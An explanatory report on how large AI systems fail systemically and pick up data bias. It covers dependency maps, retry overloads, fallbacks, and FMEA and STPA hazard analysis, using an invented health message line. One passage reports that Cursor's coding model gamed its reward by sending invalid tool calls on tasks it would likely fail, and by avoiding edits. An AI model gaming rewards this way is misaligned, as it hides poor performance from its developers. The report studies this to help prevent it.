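# Anticipating systemic failures and data bias in large AI systems

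## What makes an AI failure systemic

A systemic failure is one that spreads beyond the component where it began, or that affects many users or organisations at once. Large artificial intelligence (AI) systems are vulnerable to such failures for two main reasons. First, hundreds of products may depend on one model, so a fault in the model becomes a fault in all of them. Second, many systems learn from data they helped to produce, so their mistakes can end up in later training data. A dataset-induced bias is a systematic error in a model's behaviour that comes from how its data were selected, measured or labelled, and it can either start a systemic failure or result from one.

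Engineers, auditors and regulators try to find these problems before a system reaches the public. They take most of their methods from safety engineering and statistics, and some from the study of financial crises.

### From raw data to a running system

An AI model is a program that gets its behaviour from examples rather than from rules written by its developers. Developers run a training process that adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, until the output fits the examples well. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) divides the work into six stages. First, developers collect and clean the data, much of it from the internet. The second stage is pre-training, which takes weeks or months, and in which the model processes billions or trillions of examples and gains broad knowledge. The third, post-training, adapts the model to its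 purpose. People supply worked answers or rate the model's attempts, and developers alternate between this training and tests until they are satisfied with the results. Fourth, developers combine the model with other components, such as a chat window, web search and a filter for harmful content. Fifth, they release the product. In the sixth stage, they log how it performs, gather feedback and update it, often with more training.

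An AI system is the whole product built around one or more models. GPT-5 is a model, for instance, and ChatGPT is a system that contains several models. The distinction matters because a system can fail while its model works as well as before. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues, 2026) argues that the weaknesses behind many prominent failures extend beyond the model to data pipelines, integration and human oversight. This is the paper's premise, not a measured result, since it uses its 9,705 incident entries to classify how organisations responded, not what went wrong.

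Different firms often handle different stages. A hospital that rents a model joins at stage four and may know little about the first three, because developers disclose their training data unevenly. The hospital also can't rely too heavily on the supplier's test scores. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evaluation gap", in which pre-release test results do not reliably predict behaviour in use, and they add that models now more often distinguish tests from real use.

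### Training data and operational data

Training data are the examples, ratings and rewards from which a model learns. Operational data are the inputs, decisions and outcomes that a system records while people use it. The European Commission's *Article 3* page, which reproduces the definitions in the European Union's AI Act, similarly separates training data from validation data (for tuning the learning process), testing data (for an independent check before sale) and input data (what the system receives and acts on). None of these terms covers the record of the system's decisions and their outcomes, which can cause the most trouble when that record is used for further training.

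Data from an AI system's users often returns to it through training. King, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *User Privacy and Large Language Models*, read the privacy policies that six large American chatbot developers had in force in May 2025, and concluded that all six appear to train on users' conversations by default. The policies show what the companies allow themselves to do, but not how much of the material reaches a model. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, gives a more direct account of the process at Cursor, a company that makes programming tools. Cursor turns users' reactions to its coding model, Composer, into rewards, retrains the model on them through reinforcement learning (RL), runs its tests and releases the new version. The whole cycle takes about five hours.

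### Two senses of bias

In statistics, bias is error that falls consistently in one direction. Schwartz, Vassilev and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a Standard for Identifying and Managing Bias in Artificial Intelligence*, contrast it with random error, which may distort any one result but balances out on average. A larger sample reduces random error but not bias, so it can make a wrong answer look more certain.

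In law and ordinary speech, bias usually means unfair treatment. American courts recognise two forms. Disparate treatment means treating someone worse because of a trait such as race or sex, and disparate impact means that a rule that looks neutral disadvantages a protected group more than others. *A Review of Fairness and A Practical Guide* (2024) uses a broader definition from an international standard, which defines bias as "systematic difference in the treatment of certain objects, people, or groups". By that definition some bias is desirable, since a system that sorts urgent messages from routine ones has to treat them differently.

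*Fairness in Information Access Systems* (2021) offers the most workable convention, which keeps "bias" for the technical fact and "fairness" for the moral or legal concern. The two often overlap. *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* (Mitchell, Potash and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of tools that predict whether an arrested person will commit a crime if released. These tools learn from arrests, because nobody has a complete record of crimes. If the police arrest members of one group more readily for the same conduct, the data overstate that group's offending, which is both a measurement error and an injustice that the tool will pass on. Measuring crime perfectly would remove the statistical bias, but the data could still reflect objectionable social arrangements, including the choice of what counts as a crime. A statistical audit can therefore expose unfairness but cannot rule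 it out, and somebody still has to decide which differences between groups are acceptable.

### Cascades, common causes and feedback loops

Failures become systemic by three routes. One is a cascade, in which one part's breakdown overloads the next or feeds it wrong information. For example, a hospital's software marks too many patients as emergencies, the staff fall behind, and the real emergencies wait. The classic case is the bank runs of the 1930s, in which local failures set off others across the financial system. Wrong information is harder to spot than overload, which tends to be visible. Popchanovska and colleagues describe how a plausible but wrong output can pass through review, publication and decision steps even when each works as intended. Testing each step separately would not reveal the problem.

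In a common-cause failure, several parts fail together because they share a component, a data source or a weakness. For example, a supplier's update to one model could make the chatbots of fifty companies that rent it give the same wrong answer on the same morning. In contagion, the failure spreads from one company to the next. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) makes the same distinction in finance. Its example of contagion is the NotPetya malware attack of 2017, which moved from firm to firm along supply chains. For common exposure, it cites an analysis of the American wholesale payment system, in which an attack on the five most active banks would affect roughly a third of the network by value. Barriers between firms can stop contagion but do not help against a fault that every firm already has, and a backup supplier helps only if it does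 not share the weakness.

Failures that occur close together do not always have a common cause. In November 2026, Americans lost access to bank accounts, flights and email in quick succession. Walker (2026), in *Why the internet suddenly broke all at once*, reported that the outages were probably unconnected. To tell whether failures share a cause, one has to know what the services depend on, not just when they failed.

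In a feedback loop, a system's outputs change the data it later receives or learns from. For example, a bank's model rejects applicants from one district, the bank never learns that they would have repaid, and the next model rejects them again. Model collapse, in which models lose accuracy or variety as they train repeatedly on model-generated data, is also a feedback loop.

Cursor's engineers ran into two such loops while training Composer, a model that calls tools to read files or run commands. At first they discarded any training record with an invalid call. The model learned to send invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because those records never brought a penalty. The engineers fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures. Later, the model began asking clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it was not penalized for code it had not written. The share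 of replies with edits fell until the engineers noticed and changed the reward. Cursor does not say how often either happened, but the first case is instructive because discarding invalid records looks like routine data cleaning.

Jackson and colleagues argue that live use also makes such faults easier to catch than simulated training does, because real users are harder to satisfy than a benchmark. This seems right for programmers, who can see that their code does not work, but it is much less convincing where the person harmed never appears in the logs, as with the loan applicant above.

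According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, the EU's AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems that keep learning after release to eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence future inputs. The rule does not bind anyone yet. The requirements will apply to one large class of high-risk systems from 2 December 2027 and to those for AI inside regulated products from August 2028, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline, which its research service updated in October 2026.

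### Why scale matters

A model that makes an error in 1 of every 10,000 outputs will make about 100 errors a day if it produces a million outputs a day. A tester who tries 1,000 inputs chosen at random has roughly a 90% chance of seeing no errors.

The average also doesn't show how the errors are distributed. Ordinary complaints procedures may be able to handle a hundred mistakes scattered over a hundred unrelated topics, but a hundred mistakes about the same drug are a more serious problem. Copies of one model repeat the same mistake wherever the same input appears, whereas human staff, who probably make more mistakes, tend to make different ones and can catch each other's.

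### What "systemic risk" means to different people

The phrase "systemic risk" has no single meaning. In finance, one of the most cited definitions is the risk of breakdown in an entire system, as opposed to its individual parts. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh, 2025) traces how European law moved away from that definition. The Digital Services Act, which governs online platforms, requires those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess listed categories of harm, such as illegal content and damage to elections. The AI Act ties systemic risk to the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models, and presumes a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations. Bengio and colleagues use the phrase for the consequences of widespread AI use across society, including effects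 on jobs and on people's ability to make their own choices.

Hacker and colleagues object to the AI Act's threshold for systemic risk because a modest model deep inside critical infrastructure can do more damage than a powerful one with few users. They accept that a threshold may be sensible for other reasons, such as sparing small firms the paperwork. Their objection is persuasive for someone checking a system before release. For that purpose, it is useful to define "systemic" much as finance does, by how a failure spreads or how many it affects at once, regardless of the model's size. Gradual social changes such as job losses, however serious, fall outside that definition.

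### A health message line

In an invented example, a health service runs a message line that receives 1,000,000 messages a day, half from each of two language groups. In each group, 10% of the messages are urgent. A rented language model reads every message and flags those it classes as urgent. It catches 90% of the first group's urgent messages and 60% of the second's, with no false alarms. Nurses read only the flagged messages and can together handle 5,000 an hour, day and night. Every month, the service retrains the model on its own logs.

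| Messages per day | First group | Second group | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Received | 500,000 | 500,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Urgent | 50,000 | 50,000 | 100,000 |
| Urgent and flagged | 45,000 | 30,000 | 75,000 |
| Urgent and missed | 5,000 | 20,000 | 25,000 |

The model sorts 97.5% of all messages correctly, but it misses four times as many urgent messages from the second group as from the first. This is bias in the statistical sense, because the error is consistently in one direction, and most people would probably also call the result unfair.

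All three routes to systemic failure are possible here. The model now flags 7.5% of messages, or 3,125 an hour if they arrive evenly, and the nurses can read 12%, or about 5,000 an hour. A faulty update could cause a cascade. If it raised the flagged share to 20%, about 8,300 messages would reach the nurses each hour, and the backlog would grow by about 3,300 an hour, with the emergencies somewhere inside it. Because the model is rented, other health services may have the same blind spot for the second language, which would make the resulting failures common-cause.

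The logs can create a feedback loop because the next model will learn from them. Nurses confirm urgency only in the messages they read, so the logs show urgent messages at a rate of 9% in the first group and 6% in the second, when the true rate is 10% in both. Anyone who relied on the logs would conclude that the second group has a third fewer emergencies.

### The order of the checks

A team looking for these faults before launch would start with what it can establish on paper, then examine the data and the models, and leave checks that need real users until last. Faults are easier to correct when found early, and the later checks depend on the earlier ones. For instance, there is little point in comparing the errors of two products' models before finding out whether both products run on the same model. The seventh check applies where the service hands work to AI agents, which are models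 that take actions through tools, often over many steps.

| Check | Question |
|---|---|
| 1. Map shared components and services | What does the line depend on, and who else depends on it? |
| 2. Analyse hazards | How could the line harm a patient, even with every part working as designed? |
| 3. Examine the training data | Did the selection, measurement or labelling of examples put one group at a disadvantage? |
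| 4. Trace the effect of decisions on future data | Which outcomes will the logs never contain, because the model did not flag the message? |
| 5. Trace model output and user ratings back into training | What will the model learn from its own text and from what users reward? |
| 6. Measure shared errors | Would a second model catch the first one's misses, or repeat them? |
| 7. Estimate spread among AI agents | If one agent makes an error, how many others will act on it? |
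| 8. Forecast the failure rate | How many failures should the service expect in a million messages, given a much smaller test? |
| 9. Release in stages | How many patients should meet the new version first, and what result should halt it? |

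## Finding the components and services that many systems share

A dependency map is a diagram of everything a service needs to work and everyone who relies on its output. It is the first check because it shows which failures could happen together and which backups would fail along with the original.

### Drawing the map

The easiest way to begin is to follow a single message. On the health line, a patient's message passes through a network company that filters traffic, reaches the service's software in a rented cloud, goes out to the model provider and comes back with or without a flag. Flagged messages appear on a nurse's screen. The map includes every company, machine and person on that route. It also includes the data feeds that no single message passes through, such as the logs the service uses to retrain the model, or a list of drug names that an outside publisher updates.

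Then the team asks what each supplier depends on in turn. The model provider may rent the same cloud as the health line, and so may the backup provider. The team can find some of these dependencies through contracts and questionnaires. Records of the addresses that the software contacts are better evidence, because staff forget services they added years ago, such as a login service. The team marks any name that appears on more than one branch.

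The map should show the nurses and their capacity as well as the computers, because the nurses are the part of the health line that is easiest to overload.

People who use a model's output are harder to find than its suppliers, because they may not have told anyone they use it. Sculley, Holt and colleagues at Google called them "undeclared consumers" in *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (2015). They also described how a model's inputs become entangled. The model learns how much weight to give each input in light of all the others, so a change to one can alter how it uses the rest. They called this "Changing Anything Changes Everything". They wrote from experience and did not count how often either problem occurred. They also wrote mainly about models that a company builds and runs itself. When a company rents its model, the change may come from a supplier that doesn't know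 who uses the results.

Even an improvement can do damage this way. Suppose the ambulance service starts using the line's daily count of flagged messages to decide where to station crews, without telling anyone. The health line then improves its model to catch 90% of urgent messages in both languages. Flags rise from 75,000 to 90,000 a day, including a 50% increase in the second language group, although nobody's health has changed. A planner who saw only the count might mistake the increase for an outbreak. Access records would reveal that the ambulance service was using the count. So would a rule requiring anyone who reads the flags to register, which is close to what Sculley and colleagues suggested.

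### Asking how each link could fail

For each link, the team asks what happens if it stops, if it slows down, and if it keeps running but returns wrong data without an error. In the last row of this table, the health line is the supplier, and its failures affect the ambulance planners.

| Link | It stops | It slows | It silently returns wrong data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model provider | No message gets a flag | Requests time out and the software resends them | Urgent messages arrive without flags |
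| Cloud | The line goes down, perhaps with its backup | Messages queue before they reach the model | The software runs on old settings |
| Network layer | Patients cannot connect | Patients give up or send again | The filter blocks real patients as bots |
| Drug-name feed | The model works from an old list | New drugs appear late | Messages about a renamed drug look routine |
| Nurses | Nobody acts on the flags | Emergencies wait | Wrong confirmations enter the training logs |
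| Health line's flags, as used by ambulance planners | Planners lose a number they relied on | Planners act on yesterday's count | Crews go to the wrong districts |

The last column usually needs the most work, because plausible nonsense sets off no alarms.

A single fault at Cloudflare produced both effects on 18 November 2025. Cloudflare stands between websites and their visitors, speeding up traffic and filtering out attacks. Its outage hit X, OpenAI, Anthropic and many other services, according to ThousandEyes (2025), Cisco's network-monitoring business. Chief executive Matthew Prince published a post-mortem the same day, quoted in Willison (2025), which explains that a change to a database's permissions made it return duplicate entries. These went into a "feature file" for Cloudflare's bot detector, a machine-learning model that scores how likely each visitor is to be a person. The file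 doubled in size, and Cloudflare's systems copied it to every machine in the network. The file was now larger than the traffic software's size limit, so the software crashed.

For customers on an older version of the software, every request got a bot score of 0 instead of the software crashing, according to an engineer's notes on the post-mortem, stas-in-ops (2025). Low scores mark likely bots, so a site that blocked low-scoring requests would have turned real people away while its monitors showed a working service. The main recovery came at 14:30 UTC and full recovery at 17:06, according to the notes.

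The failure came from an input file and a fixed limit, not from a bad prediction by the bot detector, so tests of the model's accuracy would not have covered it. No one could reasonably expect a hospital to know about a file inside Cloudflare, but the hospital's map could easily have shown that its main chatbot and its backup both relied on Cloudflare.

Outages also create unrecorded dependencies when staff adopt temporary workarounds that nobody later undoes. Krebs on Security (2025) published a list of questions for affected organisations, including whether staff had moved work to personal devices or opened new vendor accounts "just for now", whether anyone planned to undo those changes, and what the intentional fallback would be next time.

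### When the model stops for three hours

Suppose the health line's model goes down for three hours and the service sends every message to the nurses. About 41,667 messages arrive each hour, and the nurses can read 5,000 of them. After three hours, they have read 15,000 of the 125,000 messages, and 110,000 are waiting.

When the model returns, the nurses again receive their normal 3,125 flagged messages an hour. They can read 1,875 more than that each hour, so they need about 59 hours to clear the backlog, which includes around 11,000 urgent messages. If they read messages in order of arrival, a patient who wrote just before the model came back waits 22 hours for a nurse.

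The service can do much better by running the waiting messages through the restored model first. The model would flag about 8,250 of them, all urgent, and the nurses could clear those in less than four and a half hours. But it would miss 2,750 other urgent messages, about 2,200 of them from the second language group, because it has the same weakness as before. The nurses should therefore still read the rest, starting with the second group's messages.

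These figures assume that people write once. Anxious patients who hear nothing will probably write again, and software does the same much faster.

### How retries prolong an overload

Most programs resend a request that gets no answer. This is sensible when one request is lost, but it can be disastrous when a supplier is overloaded. Suppose the model provider can handle 60,000 requests an hour from the health line, which needs only 41,667. The line's software waits ten seconds for each answer and tries each request up to four times. The provider takes requests in order and keeps working on those the software has abandoned.

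In ten seconds the provider can complete about 167 requests. If more than that are in the queue, the provider runs at full capacity, but each answer arrives after the software has stopped waiting and sent the request again. A fifteen-second pause is enough to create such a queue. Demand then climbs towards four times its normal level, or about 167,000 requests an hour, and the queue keeps growing even though the original fault is gone.

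When software at several levels retries failed requests, the attempts multiply. If the patient's app, the service's software and the provider's gateway each make up to four attempts, one message can generate 64 requests.

Engineers can break the loop in several ways. They can make the software wait longer after each failure, by a partly random interval, so that the retries do not all arrive together. They can set the provider to discard any request older than ten seconds. They can also cap retries at, say, 10% of ordinary traffic. With that cap, the health line would send at most about 45,800 requests an hour, and the queue would shrink because this is below the 60,000 the provider can handle.

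This problem has occurred during real recoveries. According to Cloudflare's post-mortem, a backlog of login attempts, made worse by retries, slowed its customer dashboard after engineers had restored a good feature file. In November 2026, a months-old bug, increased traffic and reduced server capacity caused Microsoft's Outlook email service to fail. Walker reported that the combination overwhelmed the servers as they were recovering.

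### Load limits, priority queues and fallbacks

A load limit turns away or diverts work beyond a set amount so that the system can finish what it accepts. During the three-hour failure, a limit of 5,000 messages an hour would mean telling 110,000 people immediately that no nurse will read their message and that they should phone if it is urgent. This is better than leaving them to wait most of a day without warning. If all 11,000 people with urgent problems rang, the phone line would get nearly 3,700 urgent calls an hour, and without enough staff to answer them, it would fail too.

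A priority queue puts the most serious cases first. The health line normally uses its model to do this, so it needs a cruder method for when the model is down, such as a short list of symptoms that patients tick before sending. Suppose the list picks out 12% of messages, which is all the nurses can read, and catches only half of the urgent ones. In three hours the nurses would reach 6,250 urgent messages, about four times the 1,500 they would reach by reading in order of arrival. The list would therefore be useful as a backup, even though it misses too many urgent messages to be acceptable as the main system.

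A fallback takes over when a component fails, but it may not work if nobody has tested it. Testing it on the health line takes some care, because switching the model off for even one hour would leave nearly 37,000 messages unread. A drill that sent 4% of messages straight to the nurses would raise their load from 3,125 to about 4,670 an hour, which they can manage. It would show whether the switch works and whether the nurses know what to do. Because the drill would not overload the nurses, the team would need to simulate an overload separately with invented messages.

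When the fallback for many driverless taxis is a small group of people, requests can arrive faster than they can answer them, as happened to Waymo in San Francisco. On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about 130,000 customers in the city and put out many traffic lights. Waymo's cars treat a dark light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo said its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day and that the surge of requests created a backlog. Some cars waited for answers and added to the congestion. The company suspended the service, and later said it would give the cars information about power cuts so that they could proceed more decisively.

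Having a car request human help at a junction where the traffic lights are out is a cautious design, and a tester who tried it with one car would probably have approved it. The danger arose when a power cut led hundreds of cars to request help at once. For any fallback that relies on people, the map should therefore show how many requests could arrive in the same ten minutes and what might cause that.

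### Checking that a backup is separate

Many organisations protect themselves by signing up with a second provider, but they can't tell from the contracts whether the two providers' failures are independent. Suppose each provider is down 1% of the time. If their failures are independent, both will be down together 0.01% of the time, or less than an hour a year. But if half of each provider's downtime comes from a cloud they share, both will be down together for about 44 hours a year.

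*AI risk surface has shifted* (2026), from Advanced Television, reports evidence from Ookla that such shared causes reach AI users. Ookla runs Downdetector, a site that collects problem reports from the public. It found that failures at Amazon's cloud on 20 October 2025 and at Microsoft's on 29 October quickly became visible to people using AI products. Ookla also counted days on which an AI app drew more than ten times its own median number of reports. Across ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Copilot, the number of such days rose from 6 in the first quarter of 2025 to 51 in the first quarter of 2026.

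That rise is weaker evidence of worsening reliability than it looks. Claude accounted for 39 of the 51 days, and the other three apps for the remaining 12. Claude had drawn almost no reports in early 2025, before its use grew, and those quiet months lower its median for the whole period. The same fault also draws more complaints when an app has more users.

Three of the largest AI services failed at overlapping times on 3 September 2026. Walker (2026), in *Widespread AI outage underway*, noted that morning that outages are common but that it is unusual for ChatGPT, Claude and Grok to go down at once. Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026) set out the companies' explanations the next day:

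| Service | Stated cause | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT and Codex (OpenAI) | A routing error | About 7:43 to 8:17 a.m. Pacific Time, with a further period of errors later |
| Claude (Anthropic) | An infrastructure issue | Over by 9:16 a.m. |
| Grok (SpaceXAI) | An outage at its computing centre in Memphis | Some services disrupted for about three and a half hours |

SpaceXAI apologised to its "impacted compute partners", so the Memphis failure affected other companies. Xinhua found no public confirmation that the three outages had a common cause. OpenAI's routing error sounds like a separate fault, but "infrastructure issue" could describe many kinds of fault. People who could not reach one chatbot may also have switched to another and overloaded it, though this is not among the stated causes.

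A health line with contracts at two of these companies might have found both services impaired that morning. Whether the cause was a shared component or bad luck, the health line would have needed a way to work without any model.

### The outages of November 2026 and AI's part in them

The cluster of American outages in November 2026 raised the question of whether AI had helped to cause them. The outages were unusually noticeable, but there were not unusually many of them. Downdetector received nearly 6 million US problem reports in the seven days to 16 November, its highest weekly total in a year. The preceding 30 days had only three major outages, compared with a typical five.

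According to Walker, JPMorgan Chase blamed an internal software bug that delayed transactions involving other banks, and United Airlines cited a technology problem. The Federal Aviation Administration, which had halted flights nationwide, said a flood of network traffic had destabilised old equipment. There was no evidence of AI-assisted hacking.

Experts disagreed about whether AI had contributed in some other way. Some told Walker that AI's ability to find security flaws has led to a rush of software patches, which cause outages. AI also helps engineers write code faster than others can review it. The homeland security secretary, Markwayne Mullin, suggested that AI systems able to write and change code could be contributing. Liz Fong-Jones, of the software-monitoring company Honeycomb, disagreed. She said the outages were cascading failures of a kind that is decades old and had "nothing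 to do with shipping code with AI".

Fong-Jones has the stronger argument about the mechanism, since floods of traffic and overwhelmed servers long predate AI coding tools. But we can't tell from the stated causes who or what wrote the faulty code, or whether a rushed patch reduced Microsoft's capacity. A company could answer such questions about its own outage from its change records, which is a good reason to record which changes AI wrote and who reviewed them.

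### What Zurich and St. Gallen recommend

Zurich Insurance Group and the University of St. Gallen published advice on shared dependencies in *The AI resilience challenge* on 23 November 2026. Its central warning, according to the summary in the university's *AI Resilience* (2026), is that AI systems that seem independent can share weaknesses, so failures could spread across entire industries.

*Zurich warns separate AI systems can fail together* (Cueto, 2026) describes two ways losses spread. Concentration means that many organisations rely on the same provider, model or infrastructure. Correlation means that separate systems make similar errors because their data or design is similar, even if they share no supplier. A dependency map can reveal concentration, but finding correlation may require comparing the models' actual errors. The study's example of a shared technology dependency is the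 2024 global IT outage, which had no direct connection to AI. A faulty update to security software disabled about 8.5 million devices.

The study sorts risks into four zones, according to how well people understand them and how widely losses could spread:

- limited losses with understandable causes, which existing insurance can in principle cover;
- losses with identifiable causes that could hit many companies at once;
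- errors that are hard to understand, where it is unclear who is liable;
- systemic risks whose causes and scale people can hardly determine in advance.

The health line's three-hour failure would belong in the second zone if other services rented the same model. Its missed messages in the second language might belong in the third zone until someone worked out why they happened. Zurich says risks can move between zones as controls improve or adoption grows.

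It recommends that organisations map their use of AI and their dependencies beyond direct suppliers, make named people accountable, and limit what each system may do. They should also test whether they can keep critical work going, override the AI's decisions and switch to an alternative.

The evidence for this is expert opinion. The researchers interviewed 36 Zurich executives and 14 outside specialists between July and September 2026. As Business Quarter's *Shared AI weaknesses threaten business resilience* (2026) points out, the study does not measure how often systemic AI failures happen or what they cost. Insurers see claims from many industries, so their executives' views are useful, but they also sell protection against the risks they describe. The Cloudflare and Waymo cases are good support for the advice to map and test, even without loss data. The study gives little help to a buyer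 deciding how much to spend on a second provider.

The study also proposes watching the insurance market for early warnings, such as rising premiums, lower limits on cover and new exclusions. Cueto cites an August report from Reuters that Beazley, QBE, MSIG and other insurers had mostly been spelling out how AI fits into the cyber cover they already sell, not excluding it.

### What Carnegie recommends

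*Load-Bearing*, a Carnegie Endowment paper published on 3 December, covers power, transport, communications and other critical infrastructure in the United States. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) worry that much of the investment in AI is going to a handful of companies, and point out that AI and infrastructure depend on each other. AI increasingly helps to run the electricity grid, and AI data centres need electricity. This appears as a circle on a dependency map, and it matters most during a restart. If operators need an AI system to restore power, and that system needs power to run, they should also have a manual method.

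The paper urges governments and companies to apply established resilience practices to AI now, before changing course becomes too expensive. It compares the present with the 1990s, when utilities began connecting their systems to the internet and exposed themselves to cyber threats they still struggle with. In a separate article, *From Code to Concrete*, Kolasky describes the work as mapping, hardening and stress-testing the systems that make AI possible.

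The paper warns that AI will gradually displace human workers and leave fewer chances for people to step in. This is a stronger argument that the window is closing than an analogy with the 1990s, which does not prove it. The health line shows how people could become less able to step in. Its nurses normally have time to spare, so a manager looking for savings might cut their capacity from 5,000 messages an hour to 3,500. On an ordinary day, no patient would notice. After a three-hour failure of the model, 114,500 messages would be waiting, only slightly more than the 110,000 before the cut. But the nurses would have spare capacity for only 375 messages an hour, so clearing the backlog would take almost 13 days instead of two and a half.

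## Working out hazards before launch

Once the team has a dependency map, it can ask how each part, and the service as a whole, might hurt someone. Engineers call this hazard analysis, and two of its methods suit the health line. In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), the team lists how each component could fail. In system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), it starts from the harm and works out how the people and software controlling the service could cause it, even if every part is working.

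### Scoring failures one component at a time

The US military set out failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) in 1949, and Ford introduced it to the car industry in the 1970s, according to the *Responsible AI Pattern Catalogue* (2022). A team using FMEA writes a row for each way a component can fail and gives it three scores, usually from 1 to 10. Severity measures the harm, and occurrence measures how often the failure happens. Detection is scored in reverse, so a high score means the failure would probably go unnoticed. The team multiplies the three scores to get a risk priority number and deals with the failures with the highest numbers first.

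| Component and failure | Effect | Severity | Occurrence | Detection | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug-name feed supplies an old list | Messages about a renamed drug look routine | 9 | 3 | 8 | 216 |
| Patients' app sends a message twice | A nurse reads the same message twice | 3 | 9 | 8 | 216 |
| Model provider goes down | No message gets a flag | 9 | 4 | 2 | 72 |

In the top row, a manufacturer renames a heart drug and the feed keeps supplying last month's list. A patient with a dangerous reaction could die waiting, so severity is 9. Manufacturers rarely rename drugs and the feed usually keeps up, so occurrence is 3. Nothing raises an alarm, so detection is 8. Multiplying the three scores gives 9 × 3 × 8 = 216.

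The team then adds a control and scores the row again. A daily test message about a recently renamed drug would expose an old list within a day. That might cut the detection score from 8 to 3 and the product to 81. Severity stays at 9, because a patient who writes before the test runs is in just as much danger.

### Why multiplying the scores misleads

The scores in failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) are ranks, so a severity of 8 is not twice as bad as a severity of 4. *Towards Quality Management of Machine Learning Systems for Medical Applications* (2022) applies FMEA to a clinical AI system, with an occurrence scale that runs from failures in under 0.01% of cases to failures in over 5%. The scale has ten ranks, so a 500-fold difference in frequency becomes a tenfold difference in score. The paper also describes the scoring as subjective, because reliable data on failures are often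 missing.

Multiplication then hides important differences. The old drug list and the duplicated message both score 216, although the first could kill a patient and the second wastes a minute of a nurse's time. The provider's failure ranks last, even though it could leave 110,000 messages waiting after three hours.

In 2019, the American and German car industries' joint FMEA handbook replaced the product of the scores with a table that assigns each combination of scores a high, medium or low priority, giving most weight to severity. Under that table, the old drug list and the provider's failure are high priorities, and the duplicated message is a medium one.

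In *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) include a summary table for AI that lists each failure's typical causes, the signals that would reveal it and controls, but no scores. For example, one signal that a model's inputs have drifted away from its training data is a rise in errors on sentinel cases, which are inputs with known answers. Elsewhere they estimate risk as the probability of a violation multiplied by its average severity. This is also a product, but of real quantities, so doubling either one doubles the risk. A new service rarely has the data for this estimate before launch.

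An average can also hide the most important case. Pan and colleagues point out that most failures of AI agents are harmless and a few are catastrophic. A sensible rule for the health line would be to review every row with a severity of 9 or 10, whatever its other scores.

### Accidents in which nothing breaks

*STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) describes a day when the car ferries of Washington State came to a standstill. A local rental company had fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled any car that moved with its engine off. The device therefore disabled the company's cars when they were parked on a moving ferry, and none could drive off until tow trucks arrived. This happened even though an inspection would have found no fault in the device, the cars or the ferries.

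FMEA is poorly suited to such cases because each row begins with a component that fails. Leveson and Thomas instead treat safety as a control problem. A controller is a person, program or organisation that acts on something to achieve a goal, and it relies on feedback to track the state of what it controls. Accidents happen when a controller's action is wrong for the circumstances, often because its picture of them is wrong. STPA looks for such actions in four steps.

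In step one, the team names the losses it wants to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. A loss can be anything that the people affected would find unacceptable. Zhou and Chen (2025), in *E-LENS*, count the loss of fairness as one in their work on a system that shortlists job applicants. The health line has at least two losses: a patient comes to harm, or one language group gets worse care than the other. A hazard is a state of the whole system that would lead to a loss in the worst conditions. Two are enough here:

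- H1: an urgent message waits more than 15 minutes for a nurse.
- H2: urgent messages from one language group go unread more often than those from the other.

Leveson and Thomas advise keeping to about seven to ten hazards and leaving causes out of them. A team that listed "the model fails" as a hazard would already have narrowed its search for causes to the model.

In step two, the team draws the control structure, which shows who controls what and what each controller learns in return.

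| Controller | Actions | Feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Managers | Set how readily the model flags messages; set the nurses' rota | Yesterday's totals, each morning |
| Model | Sends flagged messages to the nurses' queue | None until the monthly retraining |
| Nurses | Advise the patient; record whether the message was urgent | The patient's reply |

The model gets no information about the length of the queue, and the managers get it a day late.

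### Finding the unsafe actions

In step three, the team asks under what circumstances each action would create a hazard. Leveson and Thomas give four types of unsafe action: the controller fails to act, acts when it should not or in the wrong way, acts at the wrong time, or stops too soon or too late. This table applies the four types to one of the model's actions, sending flagged messages to the queue.

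| Type | Unsafe action | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Missing | The model does not send an urgent message written in the second language | H1, H2 |
| Wrong | The model sends routine messages while urgent ones are waiting | H1 |
| Mistimed | The model sends an urgent message an hour after it arrives | H1 |
| Stopped too soon | The model stops sending during an update, while patients are still writing | H1 |
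| Continued too long | The model keeps sending messages to the queue after it is full | H1 |

Each entry has to state the circumstances, because an analyst can't tell whether "the model sends a message" is unsafe without a condition such as "while the queue is full".

The next step is to reverse each entry to make a rule. A person has to think about each result, as the health line shows. Reversing the last row gives "the model must not send messages when the queue is full". Following that rule would create the hazard in the top row, because new emergencies would never reach a nurse. The rule has to deal with the full queue while keeping everyone in it visible to the nurses.

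### From a scenario to a testable requirement

In step four, the team explains how each unsafe action could happen. Suppose the developers retrain the model to miss fewer emergencies. The new version does miss fewer and passes its accuracy tests, but it flags 20% of messages instead of 7.5%. The queue grows by about 3,300 messages an hour, as it would after a faulty update. The model keeps sending messages because it has no information about the queue. The nurses assume that the managers know. The managers see the total the next morning and assume it was a busy day.

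Every part has worked as designed, so an FMEA team might have no row for it. The scenario also shows where the remedy belongs, which is in the missing feedback and not in the model. The nurses can read 1,250 messages in 15 minutes, so the team could write this requirement:

*When more than 1,250 flagged messages are waiting, the service must alert the duty manager within one minute and move messages from patients who ticked a danger symptom to the front of the queue. The model must continue to flag messages.*

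A tester can check this without any patients by sending invented messages to a copy of the system at a rate that produces about 8,300 flags an hour, and clearing the flags at the nurses' pace of 5,000 an hour. The queue should pass 1,250 flags after about 23 minutes, and the service passes the test if the alert arrives by minute 24.

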